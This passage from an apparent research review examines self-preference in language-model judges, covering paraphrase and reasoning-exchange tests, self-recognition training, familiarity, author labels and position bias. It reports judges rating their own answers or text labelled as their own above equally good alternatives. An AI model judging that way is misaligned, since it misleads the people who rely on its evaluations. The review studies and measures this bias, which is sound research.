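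They checked the synonym edits with human raters, ratings from o3 and outside judges, but report none of these checks for the paraphrases. Outside judges would be especially useful, because if they also chose the competitor's answer less often after it was paraphrased, the paraphrase probably made it worse. A tester could also have the judge paraphrase its own answer, so that both texts are paraphrased. Having another model of similar ability paraphrase the competitor's answer would separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of the judge's style.

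Mahbub and Feng also leave open what paraphrasing does when the judge's own answer is the right one. If paraphrasing makes a judge choose its own answer more often, accuracy should rise on those pairs. DeepSeek-V3's answer was better in 66% of its comparisons, so if its accuracy rose 3 points on those and fell 3 points on the rest, its overall accuracy would rise by about 1 point, even though it would miss more of its own errors.

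| | Synonym replacement | Judge paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer edited | The judge's own | The competitor's |
| Editor | Llama-3.3-70B | The judge |
| What changes | Two words | The wording of the whole reason |
| What stays | Both options, the argument, the competitor's answer | Both options, the judge's own answer and, if the paraphrase is faithful, the argument |
| Self-recognition | Falls | Rises |
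| Harmful self-preference | Falls | Rises |
| Quality checks reported | Human raters, o3, outside judges | None |
| What it shows | Small changes of wording can shift a verdict | Favouritism can persist when the styles match; the cause of the increase is uncertain |

### Exchanging the reasoning

To find out whether style or belief has more influence, Mahbub and Feng set them against each other:

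1. Take a pair in which the judge chose the wrong option and the competitor the right one.
2. Have the judge write a reason for the competitor's option.
3. Have the competitor write a reason for the judge's option.
4. Show the judge the two new answers and ask which is correct.
5. Compare the verdict with the one on the original pair.

Both models have to write new reasons, because moving the old ones across would produce answers that contradict themselves.

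Here is an invented question about a story: "Why did Mara put out the lighthouse lamp?" The judge answered that she wanted to save oil, which is wrong. The competitor answered that she wanted to hide the harbour, which is right. Two options and two writers make four possible answers:

| | Reason written by the judge | Reason written by the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| **To save oil** (the judge's option, wrong) | "Mara checks the oil twice that evening, demonstrating her concern about the supply." | "The text mentions that oil was short, so she saved it." |
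| **To hide the harbour** (the competitor's option, right) | "Mara puts out the lamp on seeing the raiders' sails, demonstrating her intent to conceal the harbour." | "The text mentions that raiders were close, so she hid the harbour." |

The original pair sets the judge's reason for "oil" against the competitor's reason for "harbour". The exchanged pair sets the competitor's reason for "oil" against the judge's reason for "harbour". The two verdicts can combine in four ways:

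- "Oil" both times: the judge's belief outweighs the writing.
- "Oil", then "harbour": the judge follows its own writing, even to an option it had rejected.
- "Harbour", then "oil": the judge follows the competitor's writing.
- "Harbour" both times: the judge finds the right option whoever argues for it.

Most verdicts did not change, but the three stronger judges, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, moved toward the correct option when it came with reasoning they had written. The two weaker judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate because the competitor's reasoning made the wrong option they had originally chosen more convincing. Mahbub and Feng take the stronger judges' shift as a sign that stronger models recognise and prefer their own writing, even when it goes against their earlier choice.

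The writing can influence the judge without changing its verdict. In the formula above, the exchange turns *a* + *s* into *a* − *s*, because the judge's own style now supports the other option. With *a* at 1.0 and *s* at 0.4, the probability of a vote for the judge's original option falls from 0.80 to 0.65, so the judge still usually chooses it. A tester with access to the probabilities could estimate the judge's leaning toward its option (*a*) by averaging the two log-odds, and the effect of the writing (*s*) by halving their difference.

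### Better arguments or familiar ones?

The pull of the writing, *s*, includes the quality of the reasoning as well as style. A strong model may write a more convincing reason than its competitor, and any reader might then prefer it. This difference could produce both of the patterns that Mahbub and Feng found, without any self-recognition. The correct option gains a better argument when a strong judge writes the reason for it, as does a weak judge's wrong option when the reason comes from a stronger competitor.

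For a weak judge with *a* at 0.5 and *s* at −0.4, exchanging the reasoning raises the probability of a vote for the wrong option from 0.52 to 0.71. This increase requires only that the judge detect that the other model's arguments are better.

Roytburg and colleagues' rerun of the reading test is some evidence that the competitor's ability matters. Llama-4-Scout voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 27.0% against DeepSeek-V3 and 25.4% against Llama-4-Maverick, compared with 52.7% against the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 48.9% against Qwen2.5-7B, also a smaller model. Weaker arguments from the small models for the right option would explain this gap, but the questions also differed between competitors. The questions that a small model got right and Scout got wrong may be unusually confusing, or the small model may have guessed.

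Comparing only reasons written by the three stronger models partly controls for quality. The judges still moved toward the option that came with their own reasoning, but by less than when all competitors were included. Quality therefore seems to account for part of the effect, and recognition or a preference for their own style may account for the rest. This control assumes that the three stronger models argue about equally well, which is only roughly true. Showing the exchanged answers to outside judges would be a more direct test, because a better argument should persuade them as well.

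The exchange also requires each model to defend an option it did not choose. The competitor must argue for a wrong answer and may do so weakly or stretch the evidence, which alone could push any judge toward the correct option. The judge must argue for the correct answer, which it had rejected, and a weak argument would push verdicts away from that answer. These two effects may not cancel out, and their balance could differ between strong and weak judges.

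The evidence for belief is clearer in pairs where the judge's own option was right. When a weaker model wrote the reason for that option, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 still chose it in more than half of the samples, although the argument for it had probably become worse. But a fair judge that understood the passage would also have chosen the correct option.

### When agreement is not a bias

In the reading test, the judge's instruction is to pick the correct answer. A judge that votes for the option it rates as correct is following that instruction, and if that option is wrong, the judge has made a mistake about the story. This is not self-preference under the narrow definition, because the judge would support the same option whoever had proposed it.

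Mahbub and Feng accept much of this. They argue that self-preference can't be eliminated completely, because the judge's verdicts would have to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest the more modest aim of keeping the judge from relying too heavily on its prior belief. A good judge should be able to revise its verdict when the competitor's answer points to a passage it had overlooked.

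In other tasks, the judge's opinion should count for less. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from the evaluation of persuasion. A text can be persuasive even if the judge disagrees with it, so a lower rating for disagreement alone would be a bias.

A model that checks its own program may approve faulty code because it repeats its original mistake or because it recognises the code as its own. The harm is the same either way, but the remedies differ. Disguising the author can help only with recognition or style, while a repeated mistake calls for new evidence or a different judge.

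To separate the effect of authorship from that of belief in the paraphrase test, a tester could replace the judge's own answer with one it didn't write that chose the same wrong option. If paraphrasing the correct answer raised support for the replacement as much as for the judge's own answer, authorship could not explain the increase. The cause would be the judge's belief in the wrong option or damage the paraphrase did to the correct answer.

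### Rewriting both answers with a neutral model

Having a third model rewrite both answers avoids some of these problems. Neither answer keeps its original style, both go through the same process, and the judge doesn't edit its opponent's argument. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this with everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style, and the researchers removed it from the gold panel so that it would not judge its own rewriting. These are the DBG scores, in points, for the two pairs they highlight:

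| Judge | New style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

All four scores fell, but none reached zero. Chen, Wang and colleagues infer that the content of the answers may also contribute to self-preference, which fits the idea of shared belief.

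The scores for the larger judges are too small to support strong conclusions. The same two Llama models had scored 0.4 and 21.6 when DeepSeek-V3 was still on the gold panel. Removing that one member moved each score by 2.9 points, more than the effect of rewriting on the 70B model.

Adding the two scores in a pair avoids this problem. The gold panel's win rates for the two models always total 100%, so the sum equals the total of the win rates the models give themselves, minus 100. For the Llama pair, the sum was 22.0 points with either panel before rewriting and 8.6 after. For the Qwen pair, it fell from 10.4 to 7.1. Rewriting therefore brought the judges closer together, much more for Llama than for Qwen.

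Less favouritism could explain the drop in Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score, but so could better answers. DeepSeek-V3 is a much stronger writer and may have improved the answers when it reworded them. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B had been guessing, and so picked its own answers half the time. If those answers deserved to win 31% of the time before rewriting and 43% after, its DBG score would fall from 19 to 7 without any change in how it judged.

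Chen, Wang and colleagues checked whether rewriting had changed the answers' meaning by plotting numerical representations of the originals and the rewrites. The two sets largely overlapped, which suggests that the answers stayed on the same subjects. But a rewrite with one wrong date or a missing step would land in nearly the same place as its original.

A related experiment separates the features that a neutral rewrite removes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that favour "student" models trained on the judges' own outputs. Their score compares the win rate a judge gives its student with the average from two judges. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 20%. The score averages this excess over the two judges and their students. A small outside model, Qwen3-8B, then rewrote the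 answers to remove one feature at a time:

| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

The bias fell in the two pairs where it had been large. Removing style or format reduced it more than changing words did, and changing words made almost no difference for Llama and Gemini. Synonym replacement may therefore leave most of the recognisable features in place. But these judges were reading their students' answers, which they were poor at recognising, so the result may not apply to a judge's own text.

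Closer agreement between judges doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Li and colleagues also tested paraphrasing on pairs with human labels, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. They took the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model and subtracted the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other model. The difference was 17.8 points without paraphrasing and 18.7 with it, so paraphrasing did not reduce the bias.

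No one appears to have used a neutral model to rewrite both answers in the reading test, where the answer key would show which votes were harmful. If a judge's own style makes it vote for its wrong answers, this rewriting should lower the rate of harmful votes. If the rate fell under neutral rewriting but still rose when the judge paraphrased its competitor, the judge's paraphrase would be the most likely cause of the rise.

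## Finding out what the judge responds to

Rewording an answer can change the verdict without showing what the judge was responding to. Researchers have proposed three causes of self-preference. A judge may favour its own text because it recognises it. It may favour any text it finds predictable, in which case its own answers do well only because they are the most predictable to it. Or it may respond to information in the prompt about who wrote the answer, regardless of the text itself.

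To separate these causes, a tester has to change one thing and keep the rest fixed:

| Proposed cause | What to change | What to keep fixed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The judge's ability to identify its own text | The answers and the question | Favouritism rises and falls with that ability |
| Familiarity | How predictable the text is to the judge | Author and quality | The judge favours predictable text even when another model wrote it |
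| Stated author | The label on the text | The text | The same text scores higher with the judge's own label |

The difficulty is that a model's own text is usually familiar to it, and may be recognisable for that very reason.

### Training a judge to recognise itself

The idea that models prefer their own writing because they recognise it comes from Panickssery and colleagues. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small model Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections, XSUM, where a summary is a single sentence, and CNN/DailyMail, where it is three or four short lines. They showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. They asked it which summary it preferred and, in a separate but nearly identical prompt, which it had written.

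On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.75 when asked which of two summaries it had written, and 0.91 when asked which it preferred. On XSUM the figures were 0.67 and 0.71. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed fairly close to 0.5 on both questions. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by more than their quality justified.

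The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, and tested whether their preferences changed too. They also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5, where 0.5 means no leaning either way:

| Training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
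| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 XSUM examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN examples | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Choosing the longer summary, CNN | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Choosing the summary with more vowels, CNN | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Recognition and preference are closely correlated, even on the collection that the training didn't use. Panickssery and colleagues regard this as initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference. They also checked whether training had instead improved the models' writing, giving them good reason to prefer it. But on average, the judges slightly preferred the summaries written before the training.

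The last two rows were meant to show that the relationship survives any kind of training, but they also suggest a less interesting explanation for it. Choosing the longer summary has nothing to do with authorship, yet training the model to do so pushed both CNN scores below 0.2. GPT-3.5's own CNN summaries were presumably the shorter ones, and the trained model seems to have picked the longer text whichever question it was asked. Every prompt in the experiment shows an article and two summaries and asks for a "1" or a "2", so a model that has learned one rule for answering such prompts may apply it to all of them. Training it on recognition would then automatically raise its preference score, even if authorship plays no part in how an untrained judge assesses quality.

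The paper reports that both models passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples, but its detailed results give Llama 2 an average recognition score of only 0.45 and a preference score of 0.49 on XSUM after 500 XSUM examples.

Models without extra training show the association too. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the summaries it labelled as its own (Kendall's tau 0.41). Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation can't show whether a judge prefers a particular text because it recognises it. They suggested paraphrasing the text to find out, and Mahbub and Feng later ran such experiments.

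### How the question changes the answer

If recognition drives self-preference, judges must be able to recognise their own text, and earlier studies disagreed about whether they can. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* attributes much of the disagreement to how researchers asked the question. It tested 21 models from seven developers on summaries, everyday conversation, sensitive questions and code. Some prompts showed two texts and asked which one the model had written, while others showed one text and asked whether the model had written it. The text appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply.

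Models often claim the better text, so a strong model can look good at recognising itself merely because it writes well. The researchers measured this with ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. When a model compared two texts inside a user's message, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 rating points by which it outranked the other writer. They then estimated how accurate models would be against a writer with the same rating:

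| Where the text appears | Two texts to compare | One text |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 59.9% | 54.0% |
| As the model's earlier reply | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so after the correction the models still recognize their own text, but on average only slightly better than chance. Results also vary widely between models. With text in the user's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an estimated 75% when it compared two texts and 51% when it saw only one. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 72% and 62%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was below 50% in both cases, so it attributed the other model's text to itself more often than its own text.

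Comparing models of similar strength supports the same conclusion. Across all pairs, stronger models were much better at recognising their own text, with correlations between rating and accuracy of 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the kind of text. Among pairs within 20 rating points of each other, the correlations fell to 0.03 to 0.27. There were few such pairs, and many came from a single developer, but most of the stronger models' advantage seems to come from better writing. The same may be true of the 2024 experiment. GPT-4 was the strongest of its three models and the best at recognising itself, while Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of the two stronger models.

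The rubric study by Pombal and colleagues raises the same difficulty. Its judges overrated their own code more often than unrelated models' code only when they recognised it as their own. When they did not, they overrated it 0.72 times as often as unrelated models' code. But a judge that wrongly believes a program works has a reason both to pass it and to claim it as its own.

### Training recognition and watching a benchmark

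A stronger test is whether training recognition changes a judge's verdicts in a different kind of task. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* gave three models this training and then used them as judges on AlpacaEval. Each judge ranked the answers it had written before the training alongside other models' answers to the same 805 instructions.

After learning to pick its own text from pairs of everyday conversations, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B instead ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. Training on other kinds of text, or on text that appeared as the model's earlier reply, had weaker and less consistent effects.

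The researchers also trained two models to identify another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS 20B was trained to do this with Qwen 3.0 30B's text, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen 3.0 30B, trained the same way on GPT-OSS 120B's text, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. The researchers argue that a judge should come to favor the text it misidentifies as its own if its preference depends on authorship, but not if the training only made it more sensitive to style.

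This evidence is better than the earlier correlation because ranking a list is quite different from answering "1" or "2". Still, the training may have taught GPT-OSS to choose text with the features of Qwen's writing, which it could also do when ranking. Training a judge to pick out some irrelevant feature, as the 2024 study did with length, would have tested for this. The experiment shows that a small amount of training can make a judge favour a chosen writer, but not how much an ordinary judge relies on recognition.

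### A taste for predictable text

Familiarity requires no recognition at all. Wataoka and colleagues proposed it after measuring self-preference in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. Their measure adapts "equal opportunity", a standard from research on fair classification, which requires a classifier to be equally good at spotting deserving cases in every group. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's:

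bias = share of its own deserved wins that the judge grants − share of the other models' deserved wins that it grants

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of its pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852, or 94.5%. They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, or 42.5%. The difference between these two rates gives GPT-4 a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two early open models, also clearly favoured their own answers, while three of the weaker judges slightly undervalued theirs.

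The measure equals the sum of the harmful and legitimate rates, minus 1. GPT-4's legitimate rate is 94.5% and its harmful rate is 57.5%. A perfect judge and a judge that votes at random both score 0, and a judge that always votes for itself scores 1.

Errors in the human votes can inflate the bias score when one model usually wins. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 2,000 of its 2,238 pairs and worse in the other 238, and people vote for the wrong answer 5% of the time. They would then record 326 losses for GPT-4, including 100 where its answer was better. A flawless judge would pick the other model's answer in only 226 of those 326 pairs, or 69%, and would get a bias score of about 0.30. GPT-4's actual score of 0.52 is well above that, but people disagree about chatbot answers in far more than 5% of cases, so its true bias could be considerably smaller than its score.

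The two answers in a disputed pair may differ only slightly. In one pair, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings before giving its list. The human voter preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Neither answer contains a mistake, so the verdict depends on whether the judge prefers an answer with the disclaimer.

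In a second test, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each one. Most judges favoured predictable text more strongly than people did, whoever wrote it. People also leaned toward it, which is unsurprising because garbled answers are hard to predict.

However, there is no evidence about familiarity for GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference, because its perplexities weren't available for the test. The researchers added newer Llama models, which also favored predictable text more than people did. But the data contained no human votes on the Llama models' own answers, so these models judged only answers they hadn't written. The finding that authorship adds little beyond familiarity comes from six early open models, two of which did not fit it.

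### Familiarity in later studies

Newer evidence links self-preference to familiarity but does not show that familiarity explains all of it. *Who Judges Matters* describes a panel in which accounting for how probable each answer was to the judge reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, leaving the rest unexplained.

The link was weaker in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, the judge still favored an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. The study tested language rather than authorship, but it shows that differences in perplexity don't always explain a strong preference.

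The link to perplexity was also weak in rubric grading. Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by how predictable they were to each judge and looked at the most predictable quarter. On code, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overrate their own output as an unrelated model's, where a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions. Predictability alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the bias on code, though the quarter is broad enough that a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than the others in it.

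A shared preference for machine-written text is more consistent with familiarity. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them only 36% of the time. Language models learn from similar data, so each model's writing may be predictable to the others. But a model's own writing should be even more predictable to it, so the model should favour it most. That happened for only 4 of the 15 combinations of writer and type of text, and chance would give 3. Any extra preference for a model's own text was probably below about 4 percentage points.

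### Telling the judge who wrote it

The tests so far hide the author, whereas Chae and colleagues had models select text instead of writing it. They gave ten models a pool of 200 pre-written story constraints, each a single sentence describing an event, character, setting or style, and asked for the 20 most useful for writing one story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections.

The selections were distinctive even without the models' own wording. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the others identified the model that made it 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. So a judge could in principle favour its own selections, but only because of the sentences they contained.

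All ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the parts depend on one another, and whether the story seems worth telling. With no author named, some judges rated their own selections much higher than the other selections. The largest gaps were 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. Other judges rated their own selections lower, including Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and Qwen3.6-35B by 0.90.

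These gaps mix favouritism with quality, because nearly every judge liked Kimi's selections. To separate the two, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model, which in words is:

score = overall average + bonus if the judge made the selection + the judge's usual generosity + the usual quality of the model that made it + the quality of this particular selection + random variation

The bonus was +0.18 points with all ten judges included. It disappeared (+0.003, 95% interval −0.05 to +0.06) when the researchers removed Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

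Two judges with hardly any gap of their own could still create a bonus. Suppose a judge gives every selection a 6, and other judges rate its selections a point below average. The model predicts that the judge will give its own selections a 5, so the extra point is counted as self-preference, even though the judge has only failed to notice that its selections were weak.

The result of +0.003 is an average, and it assumes all the judges share the same bonus. When the bonus could differ between judges, it varied with a standard deviation of 0.41 points across the full ten. That is large compared with the average, so some judges may well favour their own selections while others undervalue theirs.

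### The effect of a label

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues matched each judge's own selections with others that it had scored almost equally. They then showed every selection with two different labels. One called it "your own selection" and the other attributed it to "another language model". Half of the labels were false, and none named a particular model. These are the average scores:

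| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The statistical model for these scores estimates the effects of the label, the true source and their interaction, while accounting for differences among judges and among selections. The label effect was 0.43 points. The effect of the true source was 0.02 points and the interaction was −0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. Across the qualities judged, the label effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the parts depend on one another.

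Comparing these scores with the unlabelled ones shows whether judges reward themselves or penalise others:

| Judge | Change with own label | Change with other label | Difference between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
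| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher scores with their own label. On average, scores rose by 0.15 points with the own label and fell by 0.28 with the other label, so about two thirds of the effect is a penalty. Part of that penalty may have nothing to do with the judge itself, because the label "Another language model" also indicates that a machine made the selection. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges thought less of text labelled as a language model's than of text labelled as a human's or an expert's. Testing a label such as "a person's selection" would have shown how much of the drop comes from this.

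### Do labels matter for real answers?

Choosing story constraints is very different from judging prose. There is no right answer, and 20 shuffled sentences give a judge little basis for a verdict, so a label may influence it more than usual. The task also provides little evidence about the other two causes. It removes the wording by which a judge might recognise itself. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should still have favoured a judge's own selections, since each model chooses in a characteristic way. But a model can choose a sentence because it is useful for a story, even if the wording is not predictable to that model, and perplexity measures only predictability.

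A repeat of the label test used 90 research proposals written by the same ten models. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the scale's range, compared with 7% for the story constraints. The label also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12, so the effect isn't simply a preference for anything labeled as the judge's own. Another model had first rewritten all the proposals in one style, so this test doesn't show how much a label matters relative to the judge's own wording either.

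The news summaries give some idea of that. Panickssery and colleagues added the name of the source to each summary, correctly or with the names swapped, and measured how strongly each judge preferred the summary it had really written:

| Judge and collection | Correct names | Swapped names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.73 | 0.32 | −0.41 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.61 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
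| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.82 | 0.83 | +0.01 |
| Llama 2, CNN | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Swapping the names reversed GPT-4's preference on XSUM but barely changed it on CNN/DailyMail. XSUM summaries are a single sentence, so perhaps the names mattered more because the texts gave GPT-4 less reason to choose between them. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, where the answers were much longer, revealing the models' names hardly changed the bias. A model may also not know the name its developer released it under, in which case a product name is less informative to it than "your own selection".

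In a blind test, the judge sees no label saying who wrote each answer, so labels can't explain any self-preference it shows. Labels matter when a system tells a model that it is reviewing its own work, as happens when it revises its own draft.

### What each cause predicts for reworded answers

The three causes can operate at once, and they may be steps in one process. A judge might find a text predictable, infer that it wrote the text, and favour the text for that reason. A label identifying the author would make that inference unnecessary. Familiarity might also sway the verdict even if the judge infers nothing about who wrote the text.

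They make different predictions about rewording when the judge sees no label:

| Edit | If recognition matters | If familiarity matters | If only labels matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms in the judge's own answer | Less support, if the judge stops recognising the answer | Less support if the new words are less predictable, more if they are more predictable | No change |
| Two synonyms in another model's answer | No change, unless the judge had taken the answer for its own | The same as for its own answer | No change |
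| The judge paraphrases the competitor's answer | Less favouritism, because both answers look like its own | Less favouritism, because the competitor's answer becomes more predictable | No change |

Either recognition or familiarity could explain the result of Mahbub and Feng's synonym edit. Favouritism rose in their paraphrase test, a result that matches none of the columns, so shared belief and damage to the competitor's answer remain the likelier explanations for the rise.

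Familiarity would also explain why swapping two words had a modest effect. In the earlier DetectGPT example, the judge's own answer had a log probability of −60, edited copies of it averaged −66, and the competitor's answer had −90. If each answer is 40 tokens long, the edit raises the perplexity of the judge's own answer from 4.5 to 5.2, while the competitor's is 9.5. The edit closes only a fifth of the gap in log probability, so most of the advantage from familiarity would remain.

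Combining the synonym edit with author labels would help separate recognition from familiarity. The tester would show the judge its own wrong answer and the competitor's right one, before and after the edit, each truthfully labeled with its author so that the judge knows which answer is its own even after the edit. If the edit lowered support for the judge's own answer by 8 points without labels but by only 2 points with them, most of the drop would have come from lost recognition. If support fell by 8 points both times, the cause would have to be familiarity or damage to the answer. To tell those two apart, the tester could choose synonyms that the judge finds more predictable than the original words. Support should then rise if familiarity is the cause, but still fall if the edit damaged the answer.

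## Testing how stable verdicts are across model families

A judge that changes its verdict after an answer is edited might have changed it anyway. Some judges give a different verdict when they receive the same prompt twice, and many do so when the two answers swap places. Before attributing a shift to authorship, a tester therefore needs to know how stable the judge is on answers it did not write. Stability varies widely between judges, and two models from one family can differ as much as two from different families, so model family explains less of the variation than it seems to.

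### Four kinds of stability

Each kind of stability needs its own test:

| Kind | What the tester changes | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | A different verdict or score |
| Order | Which answer comes first | A different winner (a reversal) |
| Format | The kind of reply requested, such as a rating instead of "yes" or "no" | Two replies that contradict each other |
| Rewording | The words of the answers but not their meaning | A different winner or a clearly different score |

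The repeat test should come first because it gives the baseline for the other three. The format test needs a rule, set in advance, for deciding which replies count as agreeing. For example, ratings of 4 and 5 might count as "yes" and ratings of 1 and 2 as "no".

A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still depend heavily on the order in which it sees the answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran the same comparisons from the benchmark Arena-Hard ten times and found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts. On a different task, comparing pairs of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. In 87% of them, Haiku picked whichever summary came second.

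### Reversals and the 50% limit

The panel in *Who Judges Matters* had one judge from each of four families. Each judge compared 1,164 pairs of answers in both orders, and none of the answers were its own.

| Judge | Parameters | Pairs with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 78.8% |
| Yi 1.5 | 34 billion | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 42.1% |
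| All four | | 55.4% |

Random wavering can't produce the top two figures. Suppose a judge prefers one of the answers and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. Its verdict changes if it picks that answer the first time but not the second, which has probability p(1 − p), or the second time but not the first, which has the same probability. So

chance of a reversal = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

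The squared term is never negative, so the chance can't exceed one half. It reaches one half when p is 0.5 and the judge is in effect tossing a coin. The limit also holds when p varies from question to question, because the average of numbers that are at most one half is also at most one half.

A judge that ignores the answers and goes by position behaves differently. If it picks the first answer with probability q, it reverses whenever it picks the same position twice:

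chance of a reversal = q² + (1 − q)²

This is above one half for every q except 0.5. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88, and Yi's 53.4% to about 0.63. Gemma's rate is far above the limit, but Yi's is only about two standard errors above it, so Yi's rate alone is weaker evidence.

The other two judges may also favor the first answer, even though their reversal rates are below 50%. A judge that decided 53% of pairs on their content and always picked the first answer in the rest would reverse 47% of the time with no randomness. The overall figures suggest that something like this happened. The four judges together picked the first answer in 77.8% of their verdicts. A pair with the same winner in both orders adds one vote for the first position and one for the second, so the 44.6% of pairs without a reversal account for 22.3 of those 77.8 points. The remaining 55.5 points match the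 share of reversed pairs almost exactly, which means that in nearly every reversal the judge picked the first answer both times. Random choices would have produced about as many reversals in which the judge picked the second answer both times. A few ties make the sum slightly inexact, but very few reversals in any of the four families could have favored the second answer.

Some judges favor the second answer over the first. In *BayesJudge*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, like Haiku, favored the second summary, doing so in 83% of 329 order-dependent comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and leaned less strongly, favoring the second summary in 48% of them and the first in 27%.

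*Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes position bias from position sensitivity, which is how often a verdict reverses when the answers swap places. A judge that picks at random has no position bias but reverses its verdict half of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures only position bias, as the difference between 50% and how often a judge picks the first answer. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. The two Gemini models are from the same family and generation, yet they differ by more than half the range between the least and most biased judges.

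### Do more capable judges reverse less?

On the reading test QuALITY, Mahbub and Feng found that more capable models reversed fewer verdicts, and that judges with fewer reversals also tended to be more accurate.

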